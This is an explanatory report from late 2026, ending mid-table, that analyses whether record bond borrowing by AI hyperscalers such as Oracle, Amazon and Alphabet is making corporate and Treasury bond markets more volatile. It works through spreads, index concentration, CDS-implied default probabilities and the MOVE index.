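Most of the money is for things the firms have ordered but not yet received. Alphabet has $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content, and Nvidia has $279 billion for supplies and manufacturing capacity. When Nvidia pays a supplier, it gets components that it can turn into chips and sell, so these contracts become a burden mainly if demand falls and it has to pay for components it no longer needs. With a bond, the company has already received the investors' money and must repay it whatever happens.

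The totals also add up payments due over many years without discounting them to reflect that a dollar due in 2040 is worth less than a dollar today. A lease that costs $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the total, though at an interest rate of 5% those payments are worth about $12.5 billion today. Companies, by contrast, discount the lease liabilities on their balance sheets, so the six-to-one ratio is overstated. The Fed cautions that its figures for these commitments are "not directly comparable" with recorded debt.

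The estimates include guarantees at their maximum, although the firms may never have to pay them. Meta, for example, has guaranteed the future value of buildings that it will rent in Louisiana, but it has recorded no liability because it considers a payment improbable. The total also includes Meta's rent for the same buildings. Meta could end up owing both, but the firms would owe the full total only if the worst happened on every contract at once.

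The commitments are still risky, because a guarantor is most likely to have to pay when AI companies are failing, which is also when its own AI business is likely to be suffering. The table excludes Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio, which came after the date of the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors used. Including it would nearly double the total guarantees, to $220 billion. The Fed concluded that the largest firms' exposure to a downturn could be much greater than their recorded liabilities suggest.

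Leases are the closest to ordinary debt, since a tenant has to keep paying whether or not its data center makes money. PIMCO found that the hyperscalers' leases that had not yet started grew from $675 billion at the end of February to $822 billion a few months later. Microsoft, which sold no bonds in 2026, has the most in the Cape Fear count, at $329 billion. As these data centers open, the companies will have to record the leases as liabilities, so their reported obligations will rise even if they sign no new leases.

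## How could this borrowing make bond markets more volatile?

Heavy borrowing doesn't by itself make bond prices swing. Suppose the hyperscalers announced in January that they would sell $35 billion of bonds every month, about the pace Goldman forecasts for 2027, and then did so. Investors would probably want a wider spread for holding so much of the same companies' debt, say 95 basis points instead of 80. The firms would pay more interest, but the spread would widen as soon as investors heard the plan, and there would be little reason for it to move again that year.

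Fortune (2025) quoted an analyst who thought continued hyperscaler borrowing could widen spreads to as much as 95 basis points, a substantial change for what was then a fairly quiet market. That forecast was about the level of spreads rather than their volatility, which comes from news investors did not expect. The borrowing can therefore add to volatility only by producing more surprises or by making prices react more to each one.

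Analysts have described five ways this borrowing could make bond markets more volatile. Fitch named none of them in the central claim of its November 17 warning, so they can't be assumed to be its own reasoning. Earlier in 2026, though, Fitch made points similar to two of them. In July, The Next Web reported, it wrote that the way markets and economies had become intertwined with AI had "created a vulnerability for credit", which resembles the argument that bonds now react to AI news. In its October US outlook, it mentioned Treasury supply and technology firms' borrowing together, which resembles the argument that the two kinds of debt compete for buyers.

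### Large bond sales that investors didn't expect

When Amazon offers another $25 billion of bonds, a fund often can't just add them to its holdings, because it may already own as many technology bonds as its managers want or its rules allow. John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson said that many investors had to sell hyperscaler bonds they already owned to make room for new ones (后, 2026, *测试市场极限！美国6家超大型AI企业今年狂发2400亿美元债券，为何遇冷*).

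That selling lowers the price of the older bonds. The borrower also has to offer buyers a new-issue concession, which is extra yield compared with its existing bonds. If a company's 10-year bonds trade at a spread of 80 basis points and it sells similar new ones at 90, few people will buy the old bonds at 80, so their spread moves towards 90. If the old bonds have a duration of 8, a full move to 90 lowers their price by about 0.8%, although the company's ability to repay its debt has hardly changed. Investors may then mark down the bonds of similar companies because they expect those companies to borrow next.

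In 2026, bond sales unsettled the market more when investors weren't expecting them. According to 许, in *美AI巨头发债2440亿较去年翻倍，债市喊撑不住了*, investors began the year expecting heavy borrowing, so spreads widened somewhat in advance and sales in the next few months went fairly smoothly. Then Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon sold $75 billion of bonds within a few weeks, and the Nvidia and Amazon sales surprised buyers. In one July week, 10-year spreads rose by 12 basis points for Alphabet and 16 for Meta, though neither was among the three sellers, compared with 2 for investment-grade bonds in general. SpaceX's bonds were especially hard to price because the company had never sold any before, which left investors with no trading history to go by.

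The problem continued into October, when *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported that credit strategists found AI bond sales "poorly telegraphed". Prices can even move before any bonds are on sale. That month, reports that SpaceX and the chip company Broadcom might raise more than $100 billion pushed up the price of credit default swaps across the sector, according to 金融界's *近5000亿美元新债压顶，科技巨头AI基建融资引发违约担忧* (2026). Buyers also hold money back for the next deal, as Travis King of the fund manager Voya explained in July, which leaves less money to absorb a surprise.

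Many companies put off selling bonds when spreads jump, which gives prices time to recover. The big technology firms may keep selling, which would make those periods worse. In Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, John Queen of the fund manager Capital Group asked whether a company that expects AI to return 30% to 50% would care about another 50 or 100 basis points on its spread. On a $25 billion sale, 100 basis points comes to $250 million a year, which is what Amazon spends on property and equipment in about ten hours. UBS's *AI growth intact despite rising debt funding* argued in November 2025 that rising risk premiums would discourage companies from borrowing too much. Even if UBS is right, spreads have to rise before they deter anyone, so the correction would itself involve some volatility.

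A better reason to doubt the warning is that bond investors now expect the hyperscalers to borrow heavily in 2027. Prices should already reflect the published forecasts, so only departures from them should move the market. Those departures could still be large, given that forecasts of 2027 capital expenditure have differed by about $330 billion. But the firms could remove much of the uncertainty without borrowing less, by publishing a calendar of bond sales as governments do for their auctions. The disturbance was also still fairly contained in September, when Queen pointed out that spreads on most other investment-grade bonds remained unusually narrow.

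### A few linked companies fill more of the bond indices

Many bond funds copy an index, and clients compare many of the others with one. The usual indices weight each borrower by the market value of its bonds, so funds that copy them have to buy more of a company's debt as it borrows more. Managers who can choose their bonds risk falling behind the index if they hold few from technology firms, because prices rise when those firms borrow less than expected. But managers who hold many of these bonds lose money if the firms keep selling new ones. A wrong call on technology bonds largely determines a manager's results for the year, according to Ryan Jungk of Newfleet, another fund manager, whose remark 许 relays from the Wall Street Journal.

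AI companies' share of the bond market depends on which companies you count. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* gives figures for the five hyperscalers and for AI-linked companies with very high ratings. Chief Investment Officer's *AI Debt Issuance Taking Up More Room in Bond Indexes* covers the whole technology sector, using data from the index providers Bloomberg and ICE. GlobalCapital's *Hyperscalers all the way down* gives a broader estimate by the Japanese bank MUFG.

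| Group | Share of index or market | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 4.85% of Bloomberg's index of US corporate bonds in November 2026, against 2.67% in late 2024 | Hedgeweek |
| Technology sector | about 11% of the same index in August 2026 | Chief Investment Officer |
| Technology sector | about 4.5% of ICE's global corporate index, which includes junk bonds | Chief Investment Officer |
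| AI-tagged debt | about 15% of the US investment-grade market in mid-2026 | Eufinger and Sakasai |
| AI-related sectors | 18% of the investment-grade index at the end of 2025 | MUFG, in GlobalCapital |
| AI-linked companies, including Nvidia | 34.6% of the Bloomberg AA index, up from 0.6% in 2020 | MetLife, in Hedgeweek |

The 11% is the sector's $805 billion divided by the index's $7.5 trillion. Amazon and Oracle made up 2.7% of that index in August, more than half of the five hyperscalers' weight.

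These companies also do business with one another. GlobalCapital notes that Amazon is due to buy a million chips from Nvidia and that Alphabet has a partnership with Oracle. If one of them cuts its plans, another may lose revenue, so bad news about one borrower can also lower the prices of other borrowers' bonds. GlobalCapital warns that trouble could reach the wider market and make spreads extremely volatile.

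A standard formula combines the weight of AI bonds in an index with how closely their spreads move with those of the other bonds. In it, *w* is the weight of AI bonds, and *a* and *b* are the typical daily moves in the spreads of AI bonds and of all the others. The correlation, *ρ*, is 1 if the two groups' spreads always move together in proportion and 0 if their moves are unrelated.

index volatility = √[w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab]

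In this invented example, spreads on AI bonds typically move by 3 basis points a day and spreads on other bonds by 1. If AI bonds make up 5% of the index and the correlation between the two groups' spread moves is 0.5, the index's daily volatility is √(0.0225 + 0.9025 + 0.1425), or about 1.03 basis points.

| AI weight | Correlation | Index volatility, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.03 |
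| 15% | 0.5 | 1.14 |
| 15% | 0.9 | 1.27 |

Tripling the weight of the more volatile AI bonds makes the index only about a tenth more volatile. Raising their correlation with the rest of the index then adds slightly more than that, even if no company sells another bond. The other 85% of the index becomes more likely to fall on the same days as AI bonds, so it offsets their losses less often.

Index volatility rises much more if AI news also makes the other bonds swing more. If their typical daily move rises from 1 basis point to 1.5, with the AI bonds' weight at 15% and the correlation at 0.9, index volatility rises to about 1.69 basis points. A broad fund is therefore less at risk from the AI bonds it holds than from the possibility that AI news will make its other bonds more volatile.

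People at index and fund companies are not very worried so far. Preston Peacock, the head of ICE's index business, told Chief Investment Officer that technology's share was far too small to change how investors approach the market. Karen Veraa-Perry of BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, said that very liquid bond funds trade easily even in times of stress. In the invented example, a weight of 5% hardly affects a broad index as long as the correlation stays moderate, which supports their view.

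Concentration matters more in the AA index, where AI-linked companies make up over a third of the debt. Many pension schemes use AA bond yields to calculate what their future pensions cost in today's money. In an analysis for Reuters, summarized by Hedgeweek, Altaf Kassam argues that a downgrade could hurt these schemes twice, because the downgraded bonds would lose value and their removal from the index could lower the average AA yield, raising the calculated cost of future pensions. For example, $100 due in 15 years costs about $48.10 today at a yield of 5% and $48.79 at 4.9%, an increase of 1.4%. Meta is the obvious candidate for a downgrade out of the index, because S&P and Moody's both rate it at the lowest level of the AA range.

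Index rules can also force funds to sell bonds. The consultancy bfinance estimates in Hedgeweek that about $94 billion of Oracle's bonds could leave the investment-grade indices if the company lost its investment-grade status. Funds that follow those indices closely would have to sell at about the same time, even if Oracle had not missed a payment. But a single cut by S&P wouldn't remove Oracle from Bloomberg's investment-grade index, which uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Fitch or Moody's would also have to lower Oracle's rating by two notches.

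### Long maturities magnify price changes

The same change in spread costs a long bond much more than a short one. If a spread widens from 50 to 78 basis points, yields rise by 0.28 percentage points:

duration of 8: 0.28 × 8 ≈ 2.2% of the price

duration of 15: 0.28 × 15 = 4.2% of the price

On a $1 million holding, the loss is about $22,000 for the shorter bond and $42,000 for the longer one. The longer bond's price is almost twice as volatile, even though the spread is equally volatile in both cases.

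When bad economic news widens credit spreads, investors tend to buy Treasuries for safety, and the resulting fall in Treasury yields supports corporate bond prices. If Treasury yields fell by 28 basis points while the spread rose by 28, the bond with a duration of 15 would lose nothing. Campe Goodman, who manages bonds at Wellington, said this protection is weaker in a market dominated by supply shocks, because government yields and spreads then tend to rise together. If both rose by 28 basis points, the same bond would lose about 8.4%. Goodman therefore preferred to hold somewhat less duration than a year earlier.

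Spreads on long bonds may also move more than spreads on short ones. Mariya Entina of the fund manager DoubleLine said that investors who lend for 30 years want a very stable business with a clear return, and that the long-term profits from AI are still in question. Pramod Atluri of Capital Group, another fund manager, thought it impossible to foresee what the industry would look like in ten years. An investor in a three-year Amazon bond mostly has to judge whether Amazon will be solvent in three years, which hardly anyone doubts. Lloyd noted in July that the hyperscalers' short-term borrowing costs had stayed steady while their long-term costs rose, so investors were not worried about repayment in the near future.

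For the market as a whole, though, the effect is small. *Hedgeweek* puts the average duration of hyperscaler bonds at 8.4 years and that of the Bloomberg index at 6.4. Hyperscalers make up 4.85% of the index, so they raise its duration by only about 0.1 years, from 6.3 to 6.4. If yields rise by one point, the average index fund therefore loses about an extra 0.1% of its value because of them. Nick Gendron, who runs Bloomberg's bond index products, likewise told *Chief Investment Officer* that AI borrowing barely affects the index's duration. Eufinger and Sakasai's claim that the borrowing has substantially lengthened the market's duration is therefore hard to accept, at least for the average bond, although the firms have added a large amount of long-term debt that investors have to hold.

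Some of those holders, such as life insurers and pension funds, are unlikely to sell quickly. They want long bonds because they have promised payments decades ahead, and Eufinger and Sakasai give strong demand for high-quality long bonds as one reason the market absorbed the borrowing so well. Long maturities make a company's bond prices more volatile, but they also make it less likely to default, because it doesn't have to replace 30-year debt in a bad market.

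### Bonds begin to react to the same AI news as shares

A shareholder gains if AI makes a company richer, while a bondholder receives the same fixed payments however well the company does and mainly needs it to stay solvent. News about AI therefore used to have a large effect on technology shares but very little on technology bonds. When a company borrows to build data centers, however, its lenders also have a reason to care whether the data centers make money. A disappointing forecast of AI revenue could then lower the share price and widen the credit spread on the same day. Eufinger and Sakasai think stock and bond markets could both fall sharply if AI fails to meet high expectations.

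The link between AI shares and bonds could be stronger where the same investors own both. Lloyd said that some investors already hold so much technology in their share portfolios that they are reluctant to buy technology bonds too. After a slump in AI shares, these investors may want to reduce their AI holdings of every kind, including bonds.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees signs that lenders are already reassessing the companies themselves. In September he noted that the price of credit default swaps had risen for hyperscalers but held steady for banks. He concluded that the market was repricing "hyperscaler credit fundamentals", or their basic ability to repay, according to Chief Investment Officer. The comparison points to a cause specific to AI borrowers, but it can't separate worry about AI profits from worry about the bonds still to come, because both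 affect hyperscalers much more than banks.

For the strongest firms, AI investments would have to go very badly wrong before lenders were in danger. If a company worth $2 trillion owes $100 billion and its value halves, it is still worth ten times its debt. Shareholders lose heavily, but there is little reason for its bond prices to follow every fall in the share price. Oracle is worth much less relative to its debt, so its bonds should be more sensitive to AI news than Microsoft's or Alphabet's.

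Some AI news could move a company's shares and bonds in opposite directions. If Amazon cut its investment plans because demand had slowed, its shareholders would probably be disappointed, but it would also sell fewer bonds, and the price of its existing ones could rise. News that should help a company's bonds can also have little effect. In June, Alphabet announced that it would raise more than $80 billion by selling shares, which should have reduced its need to borrow. The announcement helped its bonds only a little, because investors took it as a sign that Alphabet would spend even more.

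Kassam adds that shares and bonds in general have increasingly moved in the same direction since inflation surged in 2021 and 2022. This weakens the traditional portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, which depends on one holding up when the other falls. The pattern began well before the AI borrowing boom, so it is poor evidence that AI news drives bond prices. But if AI news came to affect both shares and bonds, investors with this portfolio would have less protection than they may think.

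### Technology firms compete with governments for lenders

Economists have long worried that government borrowing crowds out private investment by raising interest rates. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, describes the reverse argument, that hyperscaler bonds draw money away from Treasuries, so the US government has to offer higher yields to find enough buyers. For example, an insurer that needs 30-year bonds may buy Alphabet's instead of the government's if they pay a percentage point more and seem nearly as safe. A rise in Treasury yields lowers the price of nearly every dollar bond, including those issued by companies outside technology.

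Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh accepts at least part of this argument. Roytburg's *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (2026) quotes him as saying that "the competition for capital is real". Rick Rieder, who oversees bond investments at BlackRock, also thinks AI borrowing adds to the competition that governments face. He called investment-grade corporate bonds the best opportunity in the bond market, according to EconoTimes' *BlackRock’s Rieder Favors Investment-Grade Bonds as AI Funding Grows* (2026). Investors who sell Treasuries to buy those bonds would add to that competition.

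金融界's *AI融资热潮席卷全球债市！年内发行规模达6.61万亿美元创历史新高 科技巨头成借债主力* (2026) reports that cloud companies and data center developers sold nearly $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier. They accounted for about a third of the worldwide increase in bond sales, and their increase was twice that of governments.

But the comparison with governments is probably misleading. Amazon is the world's fourth-largest bond issuer in this count, with sales of roughly $100 billion. The governments of the United States, Japan, Britain, Germany, France and Italy each borrow more than that in a normal year. The count must therefore exclude much government debt, most likely the bonds sold at regular auctions.

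*Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) summarizes a sceptical article by FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets blog. The article found that the Treasury market was still growing faster than the corporate bond market. It accepted that technology firms were adding long-term debt to the market, but saw no good evidence that they were the main reason for higher Treasury yields.

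ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS also rejects the idea that Amazon and the government must divide a fixed pool of savings. Banks create new deposits when they lend, and investors can rearrange what they own. Investors' willingness to bear the price risk of long-term bonds at current yields may be scarce instead. This argument is more modest than Ma's and implies that AI borrowing should mostly raise long-term yields, with little effect on short-term ones. On the day of Fitch's warning, *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reported that experts disagreed about the effect on interest rates as insurers and pension funds turned to technology debt.

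It is hard to tell how much technology borrowing contributed to the rise in yields during 2026, because the Fed also raised its policy rate, the government kept borrowing heavily, and oil prices threatened to push up inflation. Fitch attributed the recent rise to real interest rates, which can increase when companies compete harder for capital, but also when the Fed tightens policy or the government runs large deficits. Technology borrowing probably accounts for some of the rise in yields, but FT Alphaville's comparison suggests that it isn't the largest part.

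Warsh may be right about why yields are higher, but a steady stream of AI bonds could keep them high without making them more volatile. Unexpected sales can add volatility because borrowers and their banks often sell Treasuries before a large bond sale, to protect themselves in case yields rise before they can set the price, and buy them back afterwards. A surprise offering of $25 billion can therefore disturb Treasury prices for a few hours or days. The effect should fade after the sale, so it would not permanently raise the government's borrowing costs.

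## Had bond markets already become more volatile by late 2026?

By early December 2026, Treasury prices were swinging considerably more than they had in the summer. AI companies had to pay more to borrow, and traders described unusually large swings in the spreads on those companies' bonds. The rest of the corporate bond market was still calm, though, and AI borrowing probably explains only a small part of the swings in Treasuries.

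Of the figures below, only the MOVE index, which tracks how much investors expect Treasury yields to move, measures volatility. Several others that commentators took as signs of volatility measure the level of borrowing costs or the strength of demand.

| Measure | Earlier reading | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spread on leading hyperscalers' bonds | 50 basis points in late May | about 78 in late July |
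| Orders per dollar of hyperscaler bonds on offer | nearly $5 in February | below $2 in July |
| Yearly price of a CDS on Oracle | 215 basis points in August | 385 on December 4 |
| Spread on US investment-grade bonds overall | close to historic lows in August | high 70s at the end of November |
| MOVE index | mostly below 80 from late May | about 100 in mid-November |

### Lenders wanted more from the hyperscalers

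The spread on leading hyperscalers' bonds rose from 50 to about 78 basis points in the two months to late July, according to Benzinga's *Bond Markets Are Rethinking Big Tech’s $1 Trillion+ a Year for AI* (2026). That was the sharpest move since new tariffs upset markets in April 2025, though 78 was still modest by historical standards. The rise brought some volatility because it came in jumps. Meta's 10-year spread rose by 16 basis points in the July week after the surprise bond sales. A steady climb from 50 to 78 would have added about two-thirds of a basis point per trading day, with almost no volatility.

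The hyperscalers' bonds continued to do worse than those of other companies. A Bank of America analysis of 10-year bonds, which Xinhua reported in late November, found that hyperscalers' spreads had widened much more during 2026 than those of highly rated industrial companies with no link to AI.

Demand for new bonds also weakened. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, reports a calculation by Torsten Slok of Apollo that investors placed nearly $5 of orders for every dollar of hyperscaler bonds in February, but less than $2 in July. For investment-grade bonds overall, the figure fell by only about 50 cents. Orders for Amazon's bonds fell from $3.20 per dollar in March to $2.50 in July, a smaller drop than Slok found for hyperscaler bonds. Amazon's July figure is also higher than Slok's, so he may have counted orders differently or included weaker deals.

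The fall in orders probably exaggerates the fall in demand. When investors expect to receive only part of what they order, they order more than they want. A fund that wants $20 million of bonds and expects to get a fifth of its order will ask for $100 million. If it later expects to get half, it will ask for $40 million, although it still wants $20 million. Amazon's $25 billion sale in July still attracted more than $60 billion of orders.

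Amazon did have to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds in that sale. Twenty basis points cost a borrower $2 million a year on each $1 billion, which Amazon can easily afford. But such a concession also lowers the prices of the company's older bonds, so it is more directly relevant to volatility than a slow rise in spreads. Alphabet also had to offer a large concession in August, according to a research note from the bank BNY cited in Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

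金融界 reported that trading in technology bonds and credit derivatives had increased sharply by October, but it gave no figures. The increase is ambiguous evidence of volatility. Investors may have been nervous, but there were also far more technology bonds to trade, and an active market makes it easier to sell a bond without moving its price.

There is less evidence on how much hyperscaler spreads move from day to day, and most of it comes from traders. Mark Clegg of the fund manager Allspring said that financing announcements were causing swings in spreads that would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. On some days, he said, the market seemed to be urgently repricing the AI buildout every few hours. A trader's impression is weaker evidence than a measured series, but Clegg's comments concern volatility, while most of the published numbers measure cost.

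### What the price of default insurance implies

The most alarming figures are the prices of credit default swaps (CDS). The yearly price of a five-year CDS on Oracle reached 261 basis points on October 8, a record at the time. It was 356 by November 25, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), and approached 385 on December 4. Duprey (2026) reported in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* that SpaceX's CDS had also hit a record by late November.

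Analysts often turn these prices into a probability of default. Suppose an investor insures $10 million of Oracle's debt at 300 basis points, which costs $300,000 a year. By convention, analysts assume that lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, so the contract would pay $6 million. The seller breaks even on average if the chance of default is 5% a year, because 5% of $6 million is $300,000. In general:

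yearly chance of default ≈ yearly CDS price ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

chance of default within five years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)⁵

At 5% a year, Oracle has a 95% chance of getting through each year and about a 77% chance of getting through all five. The implied chance of default is therefore about 23%. The same method gives results close to the published estimates:

| Company and date | CDS price | Implied chance per year | Implied chance over five years | Published estimate |
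|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, October 8 | 261 | 4.4% | 20% | above 20% |
| Oracle, December 4 | 385 | 6.4% | 28% | |
| CoreWeave, October | 1,100 | 18.3% | 64% | about 64% |

The estimate for CoreWeave comes from S&P Global Market Intelligence, a data business, as reported by Xinhua. It was 30% a year earlier. Small differences in method matter at such high prices. If default risk is assumed to build up continuously instead of in yearly steps, the estimate for CoreWeave falls to about 60%, while Oracle's at 300 basis points falls only from 23% to 22%.

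These percentages overstate how often investors should expect such companies to default. The seller of a CDS wants to be paid for bearing risk as well as for the average loss, particularly since a wave of AI defaults would probably come when the seller's other investments were also doing badly. If 100 of Oracle's 300 basis points were payment for bearing risk, the remaining 200 would imply about a 16% chance of default over five years instead of 23%. The price can also rise because banks that have lent to Oracle's projects want protection and few investors want to sell it, even if nobody thinks Oracle has become more likely to default.

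In October, for example, Nvidia's CDS implied a chance of default above 7% over five years, although the company was one of the most profitable in the world. Fewer than 1% of companies with ratings as high as Nvidia's have defaulted within five years.

The implied chance of default also depends on the assumed loss. A price of 300 basis points implies a five-year chance of about 17% if lenders would lose 80% in a default, and 32% if they would lose 40%. The calculation is therefore more useful for following one company over time than for judging how likely it is to fail. On that basis, investors were clearly more worried about Oracle in December than in October.

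They had reasons specific to Oracle. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026) put the company's total debt at $125.3 billion, with another $288 billion in data center leases that had not yet started. Management didn't expect positive free cash flow until the second half of fiscal 2028.

Oracle's CDS also appears to have become more volatile, judging by the reported moves. Its price rose by about 10.5 basis points on October 8, by 17 in the move reported on November 25, and by 21 on December 4. These were increases of roughly 4%, 5% and 6%, so the moves grew even relative to the higher price. However, news outlets reported these days because they set records, and didn't report quieter ones. The price also fell at times. It was 371 around the end of November, and the December 4 figures imply that it was about 364 the day before.

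The jump on December 4 followed reports that OpenAI, a major Oracle customer, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. According to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, Oracle's shares fell 7.8% and the yield on its 2031 bonds reached 8.47%. Shareholders and lenders were reacting to the same AI news, as analysts had warned they would.

### Most other corporate bonds stayed calm

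Little of this strain reached other companies. In August, The Star's *Big Tech’s debt drives credit risk* noted that overall corporate spreads remained close to historic lows. In September, Reuters reported that investors were cautious about AI-related bonds but were bidding eagerly for those of banks and industrial companies. Loren Moran, who manages bonds at Wellington, said that recent bond sales to pay for acquisitions in the drug and insurance industries had needed little or no concession. Buyers had money to invest and wanted to put it outside AI.

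The calm lasted through November's share sell-offs. On November 30, Brill put investment-grade spreads in the high 70s and wrote that the heavy supply of new bonds had not affected the broader market. He attributed part of the demand to the total yield on investment-grade bonds, which had been lower about 80% of the time over the past decade. An insurer that needs a certain income may be willing to buy at that yield even if the spread is thin, because most of the income comes from the high government bond yield to which the spread is added.

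A broad index, however, would barely move if the hyperscalers ran into trouble, because they make up less than 5% of it. If their spreads widened by 28 basis points, as they did between May and July, and nothing else changed, the index's spread would rise by only about 1.4 basis points. Slightly stronger demand for other companies' bonds would cancel that out, and the Reuters report suggests that the hyperscalers' borrowing was sending buyers to those bonds. The index therefore shows that the strain hadn't spread, but it is a poor measure of how severe the strain was for AI borrowers.

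Occasional readings can also miss swings, since a spread could be near 78 in both August and November but have moved sharply in between. But a serious widening across the whole market would probably have been big news, and reports from August, September and November all describe spreads as narrow or the broader market as unaffected.

### Treasuries became more volatile in the autumn

The MOVE index measures how volatile investors expect Treasury yields to be. It is based on the prices of options, contracts that pay out if yields move far enough. When investors expect bigger moves, they pay more for options and the index rises. A reading of 100 corresponds to roughly a 68% chance that yields a year from now will be within one percentage point of today's level, or a typical daily move of about 6.3 basis points. A reading of 80 corresponds to a typical daily move of about 5 basis points.

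The MOVE index was mostly below 80 from late May, though it fluctuated. It rose in late August after two weeks of declines, according to the exchange company Cboe's market summary, *VOL REPORT* (2026). A month later, Qiu (2026) in *Morning Bid* compared the normally quiet Treasury market to South Korean shares driven by small investors. On November 16, the day before Fitch's warning, MarketWatch's *Bond-market volatility is exploding higher* (2026) reported that the index had passed 113 in early October and then settled at around 100.

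Actual yields also moved a lot. The 10-year Treasury yield reached about 5.33% in early October, its highest in 24 years, and fell to 4.8% about a month later. That fall of 53 basis points was nearly twice the typical monthly change at a MOVE reading of 100, which is about 29 basis points, though picking the highest and lowest points makes the fall look more unusual than it was. The yield then climbed back above 5%.

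The most extreme day was October 22, when the 10-year Treasury yield fell 19.3 basis points, its biggest daily move since March 2023. MarketWatch's *Treasury yields see extreme plunge. Why investors are ducking for cover* (2026) found only 15 trading days in the past decade with a move of 19 basis points or more in either direction. Since 10-year Treasuries have a duration of a little under 8, holders gained about 1.5% that day, while a fund that had bet on rising yields would have lost money.

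The Treasury market was already volatile when Fitch issued its forecast, but it had been more volatile before. October's peak was the second highest of 2026, and the highest probably came in the spring, since readings after late May had been low. Harley Bassman, who created the index in 1994, noted that high readings were common in the 1990s. He thought a reading of 100 looked more normal than the low readings in years when the Federal Reserve kept interest rates artificially low.

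### What bonds did when AI shares fell

Shares in AI companies fell hard twice in November. On November 5 the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 5.5%. The day before had been the stock market's best in three months. Investors worried that expensive borrowing would slow data center construction, the Associated Press reported in *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Democratic victories in the midterm elections on November 3 had also made it more likely that governments would pause some construction.

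On November 20, the S&P 500 fell another 3.7% and closed more than 10% below its record. The Nasdaq fell 5.3%, erasing its gains for the year. Rennison (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify* that the concerns had begun with whether future profits would justify AI companies' debt-funded spending. Supply shortages and the leadership crisis at Nvidia had since added to them. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* that some on Wall Street were calling the selloff a panic.

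Treasuries protected investors on only some of the days when AI shares fell. On October 22, the Nasdaq dropped 2.6% and Treasuries had their extraordinary rally. On November 5, yields were steady early in the day after falling sharply following the elections, according to the Associated Press' *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026). On November 16, all the main US share indices were sharply lower, but the 10-year yield was down only 3 basis points, at 5.12%.

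That was about 0.3 percentage points above the yield's low in early November, so 10-year Treasuries had lost roughly 2.5% of their value while technology shares kept falling. A week or two is far too short to establish that Treasuries no longer protect investors when shares fall, and October 22 is strong evidence that they still can.

Corporate bonds held up better than shares in November. Ten days after the second sell-off, investment-grade spreads were still in the high 70s of basis points. Lenders apparently thought the fall in share prices would hurt shareholders and a few heavily indebted AI companies but have little effect on most borrowers' ability to repay.

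### How much did AI borrowing contribute?

For the hyperscalers' own bonds, AI borrowing is probably the main cause. A rise in the Fed's policy rate doesn't directly affect credit spreads. Oil prices and federal deficits could still widen them indirectly, for instance by making a recession more likely, but then other companies' spreads should have widened too, and they mostly didn't. Portfolio managers told Reuters that they wanted concessions because the hyperscalers were borrowing so much and so unpredictably, not because they were worried about defaults.

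The case is much weaker for Treasuries, partly because of timing. Hyperscaler spreads widened fastest between late May and late July, during the summer's run of very large bond sales. The MOVE index mostly stayed below 80 in that period and jumped only in early October, after the Fed's September rate increase. Reports of the next big AI financings also came out in October, so timing alone can't rule out those financings as a cause.

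The Fed had also become less predictable. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, says less than his recent predecessors about where interest rates are going and wants the Fed to learn from market prices. Investors therefore have to guess more for themselves, and they revise their guesses when news arrives. Luis Alvarado of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute thought this had brought large swings closer to the norm. If he and Bassman are right, Treasuries would have become more volatile in 2026 even without an AI boom.

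Oil and government borrowing also mattered. Analysts quoted in *Investors see surge in US Treasuries emerging as new market risk* (Fitzgerald, September 2026) attributed the rise in yields to oil prices, inflation and increased spending. Ma reported that the federal deficit was on course for $2 trillion in the fiscal year. That is nearly nine times the hyperscaler bonds that Brill counted for 2026. Like hyperscaler borrowing, a deficit adds to volatility mainly when it is bigger than investors expected.

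Some of the swings came from hedging within the bond market itself. When yields rise, fewer homeowners refinance, so investors in mortgage bonds wait longer to be repaid and the duration of their holdings increases. Many sell Treasuries to reduce that duration, which pushes yields up further. Matthews and Chavez-Dreyfuss (2026), in *Analysis-US yield surge triggers mortgage hedging, adds to bond market pressure*, reported that this was happening in October. The process also works in reverse, so it can magnify falls in yields too.

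AI affected Treasuries on October 22 through share prices rather than borrowing. Dustin Reid of Mackenzie Investments thought investors were moving money out of shares because they feared that the AI boom had gone too far. Robert Tipp of the fund manager PGIM also pointed to the Middle East, France's problems and investors who had bet on several more Fed rate increases. The largest daily move in Treasury yields that autumn was a fall, whereas heavy AI borrowing should push yields up by competing for lenders.

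The two effects of AI can trigger each other. Higher yields make data centers more expensive to finance, which hurts AI shares, and a slump in those shares can send investors into Treasuries and bring yields down again. Higher yields would hurt technology firms much less if they paid for everything in cash. If they rely more on debt in 2027, Treasury yields could swing more even if every new bond sells.

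## Do S&P and Moody's see the same risk?

S&P and Moody's share much of Fitch's concern about AI borrowing, but their main forecasts for 2027 differ. S&P expects markets to remain volatile and credit to cost more. Moody's expects weaker credit conditions and more risk for the banks and funds that finance data centers. Both think most hyperscalers can carry more debt.

| | Fitch | S&P | Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
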